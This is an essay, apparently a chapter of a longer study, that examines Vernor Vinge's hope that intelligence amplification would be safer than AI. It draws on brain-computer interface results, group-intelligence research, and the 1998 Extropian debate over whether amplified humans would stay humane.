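Amplification tools also differ in what they improve. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that a calculator helps its user get the right answer by doing the mathematics, without making the user any better at it. They count such help as intellectual augmentation, but call it enhancement only if it changes how the person functions. A clinician who adopts a program's diagnosis gets better results with the same mind as before, whereas Vinge's more radical projects were meant to change the mind itself.

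### Links into the brain

Vinge wrote that a brain–computer interface carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. He added that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about one million bits per second.

The lower figure was higher than ordinary communication requires. Speaking, reading, Morse code and moving a mouse all carry between 1 and 50 bits per second. In 2023 Sean Metzger and colleagues described a woman who had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke, the kind of patient Vinge had in mind. They placed 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain. When she silently tried to speak, a program turned the signals into text at 78 words per minute, from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A choice among 1,024 words conveys at most ten bits, so the raw rate was at most 13 bits per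 second, or nearer nine after allowing for the errors.

Other results from those years are in the same range. Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words per minute in 2023 with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but about 24% of the words were wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, could converse at about 32 words per minute with 97.5% of the words correct. Neuralink reported that its first patient controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. Even if every word in the 125,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, which exaggerates the information conveyed, none of these systems would reach 20 bits per second. Vinge was right that such links would be useful, though patients needed only about a tenth of the speed he named.

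Nine bits per second is a great deal for a person who cannot speak. A healthy person already talks at around 150 words per minute, so an implant would be a slower way to communicate and would require brain surgery. Erler and Müller do see some enhancement in these devices, because healthy people cannot control a computer by thought, and they call this a "therapeutic enhancement". But a new way to move a cursor does not make its user more intelligent, and implants carry risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage that few people would accept for convenience.

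Experiments aimed at improving thinking itself have been modest. Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, in patients who already had electrodes there for epilepsy. In 2018 they reported that stimulation with patterns taken from each patient's successful recall improved memory scores by about a third compared with no stimulation. Nobody showed that the patients did better than healthy people. Companies also sell headbands that measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and are supposed to train attention. Some Chinese schools have tried one made by BrainCo, but Erler and Müller note doubts about whether such devices measure attention reliably.

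The optic nerve was a sound choice for a fast connection. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure. Putting information in is much harder. In a trial published in 2025, people with macular degeneration received the PRIMA implant, a 378-pixel chip placed under the retina. Of the 32 patients tested after a year, 26 could see significantly better. If each pixel switched on or off thirty times a second, the chip would deliver about 11,000 bits per second, roughly one per cent of what Vinge had hoped for. The chip also replaces a damaged part of an existing path, whereas Vinge warned that adding a new path beside the existing ones would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was still developing in the embryo.

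These results count heavily against the claim that amplification is the easier path. Engineers found it easier to train a separate network on text than to exchange text with a brain at the speed of speech. The speech decoders also depend on neural networks to interpret the signals and on language models to correct the wording, so in this field AI had to advance before amplification could.

### Groups and the Internet

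Vinge wanted software that would make a team more effective than its members, and suggested treating the group as "a combination organism" with its own rules of order. Such rules might keep a discussion on topic and separate members' expertise from their egos. He meant this for teams with a shared task, and thought that in politics the software would just enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

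On some problems, a group can do better than its best member. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had 760 students, alone or in groups of two to five, work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits. Their 2006 paper reports that groups of three or more needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals. A correct idea is easy to recognise in a problem like this one, but not in most political or moral questions.

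Anita Woolley and colleagues are often cited as having shown that groups have an intelligence of their own. In 2010 they gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks and found that a group that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Members' intelligence only weakly predicted how well a group did across the tasks, and how evenly they took turns to speak predicted it better. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the weak link with intelligence in 2017, after finding in their own experiments that members' IQ accounted for most of the difference between groups. This research compares groups with one another, and a group can rank high among them and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

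Vinge had larger groups in mind for the Internet. In 2005 he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and hoped that networks would let very many thoughtful people follow events and offer safe counsel. A chess game in 1999 was an early trial of this idea. Kasparov played on the Internet against everyone who cared to join, and his opponents chose each move by vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, put the number of voters at more than 50,000. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

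The protein-folding game Foldit came closer to what Vinge had proposed. The first project on his list was to bring human intuition to "hill-climbing problems", in which a program improves a solution by small steps and can get stuck when every small step makes the solution worse. Computer protein folding is one such problem. Foldit gave players three-dimensional displays and tools for reshaping the protein, while software handled the small adjustments. Seth Cooper and colleagues reported in 2010 that players beat the leading program, Rosetta, on five of ten test proteins and matched it on three. Players were willing to make a structure temporarily worse to rearrange it. The following year, players worked out the shape of a viral enzyme in about three weeks, after specialists had failed for more than a decade.

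For some years, then, ordinary people on the Internet working with a program did better science than the program alone. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, without players, predicted the structures of most of the proteins in the field's standard competition almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. The human advantage on the original problem had lasted about a decade. Foldit's players went on to other work, including designing new proteins.

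AI can also take the place of other people in a group. For their 2025 paper *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems to solve alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, so a second person still had some value. But the experiment didn't test AI working alone, so the results don't show how much people added to what it could do without them.

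### Amplified people and unaided machines

Vinge was right that useful amplification would come easily. A workstation, a search engine or a chess program makes its user more capable immediately. But his argument depended on the stronger claim that amplification would reach *superhuman* ability before machines did, and machines usually got there first. Deep Blue beat Kasparov a year before anyone played Advanced Chess. Foldit is the best case for Vinge because its players outperformed the machines of their time, but their lead over AI did not last.

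People can also keep taking part in work after they stop adding much to it. Nickel estimated that centaurs made up 83% of the field in the 2014 Freestyle Battle, when the human partner added perhaps thirty rating points. Three years later, an engine won the Ultimate Challenge.

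## Vinge's doubts that superhuman people would be humane

In most projects that resembled Vinge's proposals, the machine eventually outgrew its human partner. Vinge's doubts about safety concern the opposite case, in which amplification makes some people superhuman. He feared that these people would keep too much of their human nature, particularly its rivalry. He also feared that, as they continued to grow, they would lose so much of it that they would no longer care about anyone like their former selves.

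### A sinister elite

In the NASA text, Vinge credits the first objection, that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", to one of his "informal reviewers". He thanks two people with whom he discussed the draft, John Carroll, from his own university, and Howard Davidson, who worked at Sun Microsystems, but doesn't say whether either was the reviewer.

Vinge didn't explain what would make the elite sinister, but an earlier passage of the talk suggests an answer. In it, he describes truly productive work as the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and he expects the trend to end in real technological unemployment. Existing elites still need other people's labour and talent, but amplified people might not, which would leave everyone else with little to bargain with.

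Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, gave the fullest answer to this worry in 1998, although he did not mention Vinge's sentence about the elite. He was one of thirteen commentators in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Sandberg asked whether exponential growth in technology would also make the differences between groups grow exponentially, perhaps until one small group dominated everybody else. He accepted part of the reasoning behind this fear: people who gain an advantage from one new technology are more likely to get the next one early. But he thought many forecasts of this kind ignored how technologies spread.

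Sandberg's example was the mobile phone. In the 1980s Swedes called it the "yuppie's teddy bear", because hardly anyone but the rich owned one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning a phone no longer showed status. He also compared several technologies and found that the newer ones had spread faster. He used the same reasoning against the fear of a genetic upper class, arguing that inherited enhancements would divide society only if the technique took much longer than a human generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely.

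Sandberg expected trade to help too. People who sell information still have it afterwards, so both sides gain. Even a group that is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from a less capable group, and the more it teaches its partners, the better customers they become. He saw a weakness in this argument, since people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with one another. But he doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field, because big projects need specialists of many kinds. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely would be between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

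Sandberg was least certain about amplification itself. He expected it to greatly speed up growth but thought it could also greatly speed up diffusion, so it might widen the gaps or narrow them.

He also noted that how fast a technology spreads matters only relative to how fast new ones appear. Unlike a mobile phone, which does little to help its owner design the next one, amplification makes engineers better at their work, including developing further amplification. Suppose everybody else gets each improvement ten years after the leaders do. If the leaders' abilities double every twenty years, they stay about 1.4 times as capable as the rest. If amplification cuts the doubling time to one year, the same delay makes them about a thousand times as capable. To keep the ratio at 1.4, the delay would have to shrink to six months.

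So diffusion has to speed up as much as invention does. Software might spread that fast if its owners allow it, because people can download an improvement within days, but surgery could not. The slowest case would be Vinge's fast connection to the brain. If surgeons had to install it in the embryo, it would exclude every adult alive when it arrived. Sandberg's argument about genes doesn't solve this problem, because he relied on a technology spreading within a generation, and in that time the first users could make many further advances.

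The argument from trade also has a gap. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, another of the commentators, expected the few who became superhuman to keep depending on everybody else for their physical needs. Vinge replied that he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. Trade can still benefit both sides when one is better at everything, as Sandberg could answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. After the tractor arrived, horses could still do some jobs, but not enough to cover the cost of feeding them.

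Vinge replied to Sandberg that geography would matter less. He expected new technologies to be so superior, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in older ones. He therefore accepted much of what Sandberg said about diffusion, but he still foresaw an underclass, a kind of "third-world" spread throughout the world and perhaps varying from one city block to the next, with "acute social strains".

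Finney and Hanson (1998) discussed a similar mismatch that September on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement. The programmer Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, because people already own so much older technology and are conservative by nature. He called the possible result "social shear", in which some people would push forward as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He added that shear strain often resolves itself catastrophically.

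### Fang and talon

Even if amplification spread widely, the people who received it would still be products of evolution. Vinge wrote that humans carry millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them regard competition "in a deadly light". He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary today, when losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A mind built from scratch, without that ancestry, might therefore be "much more benign" than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". A kernel is the core of an operating system, on which all other programs depend. If the metaphor holds, amplified people would use their new abilities to pursue the old motives.

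This doubt reverses the case for amplification, because the human origin that was supposed to make amplified minds safe becomes the reason to fear them. Vinge's evidence also supports a fear of amplified humans better than it supports his fear of machines. To show how badly a superhuman mind might treat people, he asked his audience to think of how people treat animals. That is evidence about how evolved creatures use great power over others, so it applies more directly to amplified humans than to machines.

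Vinge claimed only that a *de novo* mind "might possibly" be more benign. A mind without rivalry could still be indifferent to people, and competitive makers could build their own rivalry into a machine, as Vinge recognised at the symposium's closing panel. Makers who start from scratch can choose the mind's motives, while someone who amplifies a person has to work with motives that are already there.

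His later remarks about machines were sometimes more relaxed. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, a talk in San Francisco, Vinge (2007) was not convinced that artificial intelligences would exterminate humanity. He expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, as he would again in 2010. His reason in 2007 was that human minds can function without massive connectivity. His host asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said. An amplified person would have the same prudent reason to spare everyone else, but the doubt about evolved rivalry is that people do not always compete prudently.

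In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited the case against evolved minds to his friend Mike Gannis. In Vinge's paraphrase, people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" that may now be suicidal, and machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people did turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to be first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted everything except that last sentence. Gannis was joking, but anyone could say the same of themselves, and others would have little reason to believe them. People who distrust one another in this way have a motive to race to be first.

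Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Nobody could stop secret military research on amplification, so he wanted public research "much encouraged" and as many people as possible to benefit from it. These measures would make it harder for one person or one army to get far ahead. But neither removes anyone's evolutionary baggage, and wide access would give new powers to more people who might misuse them. Wide access is safer only if the careful majority can restrain the rest. Vinge later pointed out that it is always easier to break things than to make them, though he took some comfort from how well Wikipedia had survived its vandals.

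### A network that wakes up with everyone in it

One of Vinge's four routes seems to avoid an elite. If the Internet and its users became a single superhuman entity, everybody would be part of it. In the NASA text he grants that this view is "egalitarian" but adds that it, too, can look like a nightmare. He takes the nightmare from Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth, leaving no separate people and therefore no underclass.

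Vinge later became much fonder of this route. In his Singularity Summit talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) conceded that first movers in the biological world had done "terrible things to their potential competitors", but he did not expect that to happen again. He thought there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would be the first to reach superhuman intelligence. Because this combination was "profoundly human", he thought it would be well placed to guide later developments safely.

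In 1993 Vinge had treated the human core of an amplified mind as a reason for alarm. The difference seems to be the number of people involved. With hundreds of millions taking part, no single person's motives would determine the outcome. That is some protection against a tyrant, but less against motives that most members share, and Vinge worried that a large nationalistic group mind could take control of policy from the government that had encouraged it. When someone at the summit asked how the group mind would reduce the other risks, he joked that he was tempted not to answer, since answering would take something as smart as the group mind. He then said that it would at least let people examine more of the possibilities.

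Readers of the later versions of the 1993 essay may not know that he ever had this doubt. Vinge revised the talk himself for *Whole Earth Review*, so the changes are probably his own, although an editor may have made some of them. The main differences in the passages about humane behaviour are these:

| Passage | NASA text (1993) | Magazine text (1993) | Annotated reprint (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
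| Amplified individuals as "a rather sinister elite" | A reviewer's point | Vinge's own statement | Vinge's own statement |
| The evolved mind | "a kernel based on fang and talon" | "based on fang and talon" | "based on fang and talon" |
| The waking Internet as a nightmare | Included, citing Swanwick | Omitted | Omitted |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule, on how to treat inferiors | Included | Omitted | Restored |
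| The same rule as a hint of a future ethics | Included | Omitted | Omitted |

Vinge kept *Vacuum Flowers* in the magazine's list of other sources and in the reprint's further reading, without explaining why in either. In both later versions he is more definite about the elite and raises no objection to the waking network. A reader who knows only the reprint could easily conclude that he feared amplified individuals and trusted amplified crowds. That is close to what he thought in 2012, but in March 1993 he had doubts about both.

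### Growing away from one's former self

Vinge thought the deeper trouble was that the Singularity contradicts people's "most deeply held notions of being". To show why, he imagined a good outcome in which people become their own successors and can live as long as the universe lasts. But he argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He called Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) the most chilling picture of this he had seen.

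This is a point about psychology more than mathematics. A mind with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, but even a thousand bits can be arranged in about 10<sup>301</sup> ways, so no mind would have to repeat itself exactly within a few thousand years. Vinge presumably meant that a person has room for only so many interests, habits and memories, and would eventually repeat them. Forgetting might keep life fresh for longer, but someone who had forgotten their first thousand years would have lost their early self in the process.

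To live indefinitely, a mind must therefore grow. When it has become great enough and looks back, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He allowed that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. He then applied Cairns-Smith's theory to a single person, whose early self corresponds to the crystals.

Vinge returned to the subject in 1998, when the Australian writer Damien Broderick defended the idea of indefinitely long lives. Vinge replied that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live a million or a billion, he would have to become something "much, much greater", to which he added, "I don't object!"

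Other people have more reason to object. The argument for amplification requires human motives, including some care for others, to survive as the mind grows. If a great mind felt little for the person it used to be, whose memories it would still have, it would have even less reason to feel anything for strangers who had never been amplified. Such a lasting change in what a mind cares about is now often called value drift.

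Vinge left the question open, and ordinary life gives some grounds for a hopeful answer. Most adults are fond of the children they once were, and many people care for infants and animals that understand far less than they do. This tenderness also evolved, so the evolutionary baggage Vinge feared includes more than aggression. But the gap between adults and children is very small compared with the gaps he had in mind. Evolution also directly favored parents who cared for their young, but it never selected for tenderness toward a former self a million years younger.

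In the 2012 talk Vinge recalled a 1982 conversation with Moravec on a river boat in Pittsburgh, apparently just after a panel at which Vinge had suggested the term "singularity". Moravec said that people who enhanced their intelligence in step with the hardware would find the change smooth and would understand it as it happened. "And I intend to ride that curve," he said. This is a good reply to the worry that the future will be unintelligible to those who take part in it, but gradual changes can still add up to a large one. If each stage of growth kept nine-tenths of the previous stage's concern for ordinary people, those involved might notice no break, yet only about half a per cent of the original concern would be left after fifty stages.

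### Merged minds and the Meta-Golden Rule

Growth changes a single mind over time, and fast connections would also blur the line between minds. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds, which differ from human ones in quality as well as speed, to communicate far faster than speech allows. Someone who has spent a year abroad can tell a friend about it for hours and convey only a sketch. Over a fast enough connection, one mind might give another the memories themselves, a skill, or part of its character. Vinge asked what happens when minds can copy and merge "pieces of ego", and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. Several minds might join for a hard task and separate afterwards, each with memories that began in the others. It could then be hard to tell which of the original minds each one was.

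Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which is based on "isolated, immutable minds" with only weak connections between them. He gave no examples, but theft, promises and punishment all depend on this view of minds. Theft requires an owner who is someone other than the thief. A promise binds a person tomorrow because they will still be the one who made it. Punishment makes little sense if half of the mind being punished joined after the crime.

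Some moral questions do not depend on the boundaries between minds. Pain is bad for any being that feels it, whether or not that being is part of a larger mind. Vinge said that from one angle the merged world is "a lot like the worst case scenario" he had described earlier, in which minds of roughly human ability serve as components of greater ones. Unaltered people would still be separate minds that communicate by talking, so the classical frame would still fit them and would be the right one for judging how superhuman people treated them.

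Vinge did think that some ethics would apply in the new era, and he saw the first signs of it in Good's Meta-Golden Rule of kindness to inferiors. Self-interest gives some support to the ordinary golden rule among equals, because an equal can return both kindness and injury, but an inferior may be unable to return either. Kindness to those below also doesn't cause anyone above to be kind, which is presumably why Vinge found the rule's "game-theoretic payoff" so hard to articulate. He suggested instead that if people were able to follow the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. By the same reasoning, the way people treat animals is evidence against it.

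The rule suits gradual amplification rather well. People partway through the process have both superiors and inferiors, and their present selves will be inferior to the selves they become. They therefore have good reason to want kindness to inferiors to become a lasting custom. A mind with no superiors no longer has that reason, unless it expects to be overtaken.

Vinge never found where Good had written this. In the NASA text's list of sources, he asked readers for help and said he clearly recalled hearing of the rule in the 1960s. People on the net had so far pointed him only to related work, such as Andrew Haley's and G. Harry Stine's writings on "metalaw", a law for dealings with extraterrestrials.

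He also suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might distinguish self from others. The two halves of a human brain, for example, form one person and communicate through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, while two people in conversation exchange only a few dozen bits per second. By this rule, a self would extend only as far as communication stayed fast, so its boundary would be a matter of degree and would move whenever someone widened or cut a connection.

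The rule is a worrying guide to kindness. Unaltered people can only talk and read, so they would be outsiders to every superhuman mind, while the superhuman minds would be almost parts of one another. Bandwidth also measures only how much passes between two minds, so a fast connection could carry orders in one direction, to a weaker mind that might never have agreed to be connected.

### Bacteria and corporations

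Vinge's most hopeful answer to the doubt about evolved rivalry is in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), an essay he wrote for the British national science fiction convention, whose theme that year was evolution. Vinge thought it a very limited view, though a common one, that in evolution one creature succeeds at the expense of another and the losers die without offspring. This view comes from watching animals, which have a strong sense of where the self ends, and he offered two other models of competition.

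The older model is bacteria, which compete and consume one another but can also pass genetic material between very different types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. This exchange also helps bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics quickly. Vinge compared the whole bacterial kingdom to a library with four billion years of solutions in it, and wrote that in this kind of evolution "little is ever lost". Oxygen poisoned the strictly anaerobic bacteria nearly two billion years ago and drove them from the open surface, but they and their solutions survive in out-of-the-way places.

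His other model was the business corporation, which is only a few centuries old. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, very few people die and its insights can often survive. Unlike bacteria, corporations come in a huge range of sizes, have internal hierarchies, and can grow or shrink as needed.

Vinge then imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which the boundaries between selves would be low and constantly changing. Competition would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". Very large minds would form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller minds, perhaps only human-sized, for other tasks. He admitted that this world is still frightening, because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but wrote that "it need not be a cruel world".

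The essay uses one of Vinge's doubts to answer another. If rivalry is deadly because selves are sharply separate, then the merging of selves that seemed so alien in 1993 could make it less deadly. Vinge's remark that modern losers join the winners' enterprises already contained this idea.

In both models, however, mainly knowledge survives. The individual bacterium still dies. The employees of a bankrupt firm live on because they have their own bodies and homes, and because the law does not let creditors seize them. A mind that existed only inside Vinge's network would have no such protection. People outside the network would have even less reason to expect to survive under these models, because the winners could copy everything they knew and have no further use for them. In the 1993 essay, Vinge's examples of what "need never be lost" were "knowledge, memory, thought", and did not include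 kindness.

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, made the opposite forecast, though he was not replying to Vinge. He said that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics, and he expected nature's bloodiness to continue at "the next level". *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* quotes him to disagree, and insists that evolution requires quantitative thinking. Metzger's premise is compatible with Vinge's essay, because bacteria are under constant selection and still exchange genes. But it raises the question, which Vinge left open, of whether minds that make room for the losers would do better than minds that take the losers' knowledge and then get rid of them.

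Vinge also considered that superhuman minds might live elsewhere. The physicist Michael Nielsen had compared the relationship between superhumans and humans to that between humans and bacteria, which share the world without either clearly dominating the other. Vinge liked the comparison, and suggested that the best superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. Unfortunately, he added, people might still have to share their surroundings with "second and third rate superhumans".

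### A human mind at the top

The economist Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate, argued that minds capable of abstract thought can understand a good deal about much more capable ones. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but told Hanson that he found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He reasoned that the self-aware part of a person is probably a very small part of what goes on in the mind, and that the same might be true of a superhuman. Marvin Minsky's theory describes a mind as a society of many simpler agents. In those terms, a superhuman would have an enormously complicated society of agents reporting to an "apex agent", which would make the decisions and be not much deeper than a human. Such a creature would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

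This picture makes the loss of fellow-feeling less likely, because an apex agent that is still roughly human could recognise its former self and might still care about people like that. But the fear of evolved rivalry still applies in full, since the part of the mind that makes decisions could be the part that inherited the rivalry, now with superhuman abilities to use. The agent would also depend on conclusions supplied by the lower levels of the mind. People can sometimes check a hunch by working through the problem slowly, but a human-sized mind could not do that with conclusions drawn from more information than it could ever examine.

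Vinge warned the commentators that his conjectures and scenarios, taken together, were "not consistent". In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' list (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*), Vinge insisted that his basic claims left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted".

Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born artificial intelligence researcher who also took part in the debate, thought the problem lay in how people see themselves. Changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". He wanted a solution that was also subjective, and advised his readers to abandon the idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process". Vinge replied to a different part of his comment and did not discuss this advice.

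People already follow this advice to some extent, as hardly anyone mourns the toddler they used to be. But it only helps them accept change, not judge whether the change is good. Someone who becomes cruel by small steps is as much a process as someone who becomes wise. Chislenko's own hopes for the future relied instead on many different minds coordinating their goals without coercion, with safeguards to keep them in balance. He feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". With such a balance, people would not have to trust any one mind to stay kind as it grew, because other minds could restrain it.

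### Abrupt and gradual amplification

In his 2010 notes, Vinge doubted that abrupt, extreme amplification would be "especially safe" because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". In British English, "bloody-minded" usually means stubborn or uncooperative, but after "fang and talon" and "bloody baggage" he must have meant something closer to violent.

The gradual pace that Vinge also thought possible helps most with the dangers of an elite and of evolved rivalry. If the leaders' abilities double only every twenty years, people who are ten years behind them are not far behind in ability. They have time to see how the first amplified people behave, and enough power to restrain them if they behave badly. Vinge did not explain how anyone would keep the pace slow, and the competition that he thought would defeat every ban would also work against limits on the pace.

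Slowness does much less to preserve fellow-feeling. A mind that takes ten thousand years to become something vastly greater ends up just as far from its origins as one that takes a week, and each small loss of concern is easier to overlook. Vinge does not mention this problem in his 2010 notes, but he does ask, without answering, what would happen to ordinary humans and to "superhumans that still have Human-like thought processes" once stranger kinds of mind had appeared. By then he could imagine amplified people being in danger too, along with the ordinary humans he had once feared they would threaten.

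## How the Extropians received the idea

Vinge's most persistent readers in the 1990s were the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome biological limits on lifespan, intelligence and freedom. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had settled in California, founded the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, and became president of the Extropy Institute. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians, most of them American. According to the Extropy Institute, its conferences began in 1994, and the movement's email list had a public archive from July 1996. *A double feature on the extropians*, a later post about that archive, lists Hanson, Drexler, Minsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the prominent members. According to the post, the Extropians had covered much of the present debate about AI and existential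 risk by 1996.

### Amplification in the magazine and the principles

The Extropians were interested in almost every kind of amplification, but mostly as self-improvement. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of the magazine, lists four articles on uploading, others on drugs such as Prozac, and a late issue with pieces on memory, intelligent assistants and information filters. The magazine also printed Moravec's paper for Vinge's workshop, "Pigs in Cyberspace", which describes how competition would strip an upload of its humanity. Two titles contain the word "Singularity", but none refers to Vinge's talk or to whether amplification would be safer than AI. Articles may discuss more than their titles show, but the titles suggest that the Extropians were not actively debating the question.

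One article, Hanson's (1994) *If Uploads Come First*, did consider what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to build human-level AI. Although every new mind would then begin as a copy of a person, Hanson expected fast, cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. Wages would fall, though total wealth should rise.

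A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one upload in a hundred is willing to copy itself, its copies do the same, and their number doubles every year, while the other 99 never make copies. After seven years there are 128 copiers, more than all the rest. Vinge worried that a mind would lose its fellow-feeling as it grew, but in this example the population's values shift without any individual's values changing.

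The movement's shared creed favoured both intelligence amplification and AI. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) expected people to end up "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". He wrote that Extropians were already practising or planning augmentation through methods such as neurochemical enhancers, computer networks, meditation and "soon neural-computer integration". He listed AI with genetic engineering and brain–computer integration among the technologies that would speed up the transformation. He favoured developing powerful technologies cautiously but opposed any state coercion to restrict people's experiments on themselves. He mentioned the Singularity only as something that lay ahead "in the eyes of some of us".

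Even for someone who expects people and machines to merge, it matters which becomes superhuman first, because the order affects the terms of the merger. If machines are far ahead by the time good links to the brain exist, people will have little to offer them, and a merger would depend on the machines' goodwill.

Vinge's fiction had given the list a different picture of how the Singularity might come. In September 1998 Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving AI, quoted a message in which Hal Finney recalled first coming across the concept in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The novel's characters are in stasis during the Singularity and emerge to find the Earth empty of people. Finney thought that the cause in the novel was a technology resembling telepathy, rather than advanced AI, and that it was joining everyone into a superintelligent group mind.

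### Thirteen comments on Vinge's Singularity

Hanson thought that people discussing the Singularity covered too many ideas to examine any one of them critically. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the Singularity, and thirteen did, including Hanson. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list. Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone he invited. Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky, whose ideas Vinge had used, are on the list, but none of them commented.

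Most of the comments were about speed or unknowability. Hanson, More, Chislenko and the programmer Peter McCluskey doubted that the Singularity would be as sudden as Vinge thought. Bostrom, Hanson, Nielsen and Damien Sullivan, another regular on the list, denied that the world afterwards would be unknowable. The second objection surprised Vinge, because people he had talked to before had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine mind equal to a human one.

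None of the thirteen directly answered the passage in which Vinge hoped that amplification would be safer and then doubted it. Hanson had asked them about the Singularity as a whole, and they had little room. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that his comment was limited to 1,500 words. Vinge also reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would make progress harder to understand than in the past. Both claims can be true whichever route to superhuman intelligence comes first. Still, several commentators touched on premises of the safety argument.

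### Human motives after the Singularity

Broderick came closest to Vinge's fear of evolved rivalry. He wrote that people inherited the impulse to love one another from three million years on the plains of Africa, along with impulses to fear strangers, guard food and kill enemies. He thought the Singularity might make some of these conflicts pointless, since nobody needs to steal what a machine can make for them. He also thought people might remedy other troubles by rewriting their own DNA, "guided by wonderful augmented minds".

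Abundance would remove many reasons to steal, but it could not end rivalry for power, because not everyone can be the most powerful. Changing human nature could address that rivalry directly, which would answer Vinge's worry better than anything he offered. But Broderick's plan relies on guidance from augmented minds, which would have to be trustworthy before anyone had repaired the motives that made Vinge distrust them.

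Brin wanted a Singularity partly for safety. He argued that ever smaller groups were gaining the means of mass destruction, so only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save everybody. This is a reason to amplify judgment more than raw intellect. Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible, and added that his kind of Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity either.

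Brin also asked whether people could design artificial successors that would think of themselves as human. If so, amplification would lose some of its appeal, because people would have another way to leave human successors. But a machine that thought of itself as human might not have human motives, and Brin left the question open.

Bostrom found three separate ideas mixed together in Vinge's writing: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He objected most to the third. If nothing about the later world were knowable, people would have no reason to steer towards a good one, because they could not anticipate the effect of anything they did.

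Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about the new world. The minds that governed it "will be created by us, or might even be us", he wrote, so people should be able to influence their values. Advanced technology would then let those minds shape the world to fit those values. His "track hypothesis" held that each plausible set of values leads to its own end state, and that once events are on one of these tracks they stay on it. He thought the minds would end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He could imagine a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but found it hard to see why anyone would build it.

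This argument does not distinguish between building a superhuman mind and becoming one, but the influence works differently in the two cases. The builders of a machine have to specify its values, or find some other way to produce them, and can make the serious mistake Bostrom mentioned. Amplified people already have values, and the harder problem for them is keeping those values.

Bostrom's reassurance on that problem applies better to machines than to amplified people. He thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. Rebelling in favour of a worthier goal was, in his view, at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. But an amplified person would start with a human psychology, and humans sometimes abandon the ideals they grew up with, for better or worse. Bostrom's comment therefore does not resolve Vinge's worry about growing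 away from one's former self.

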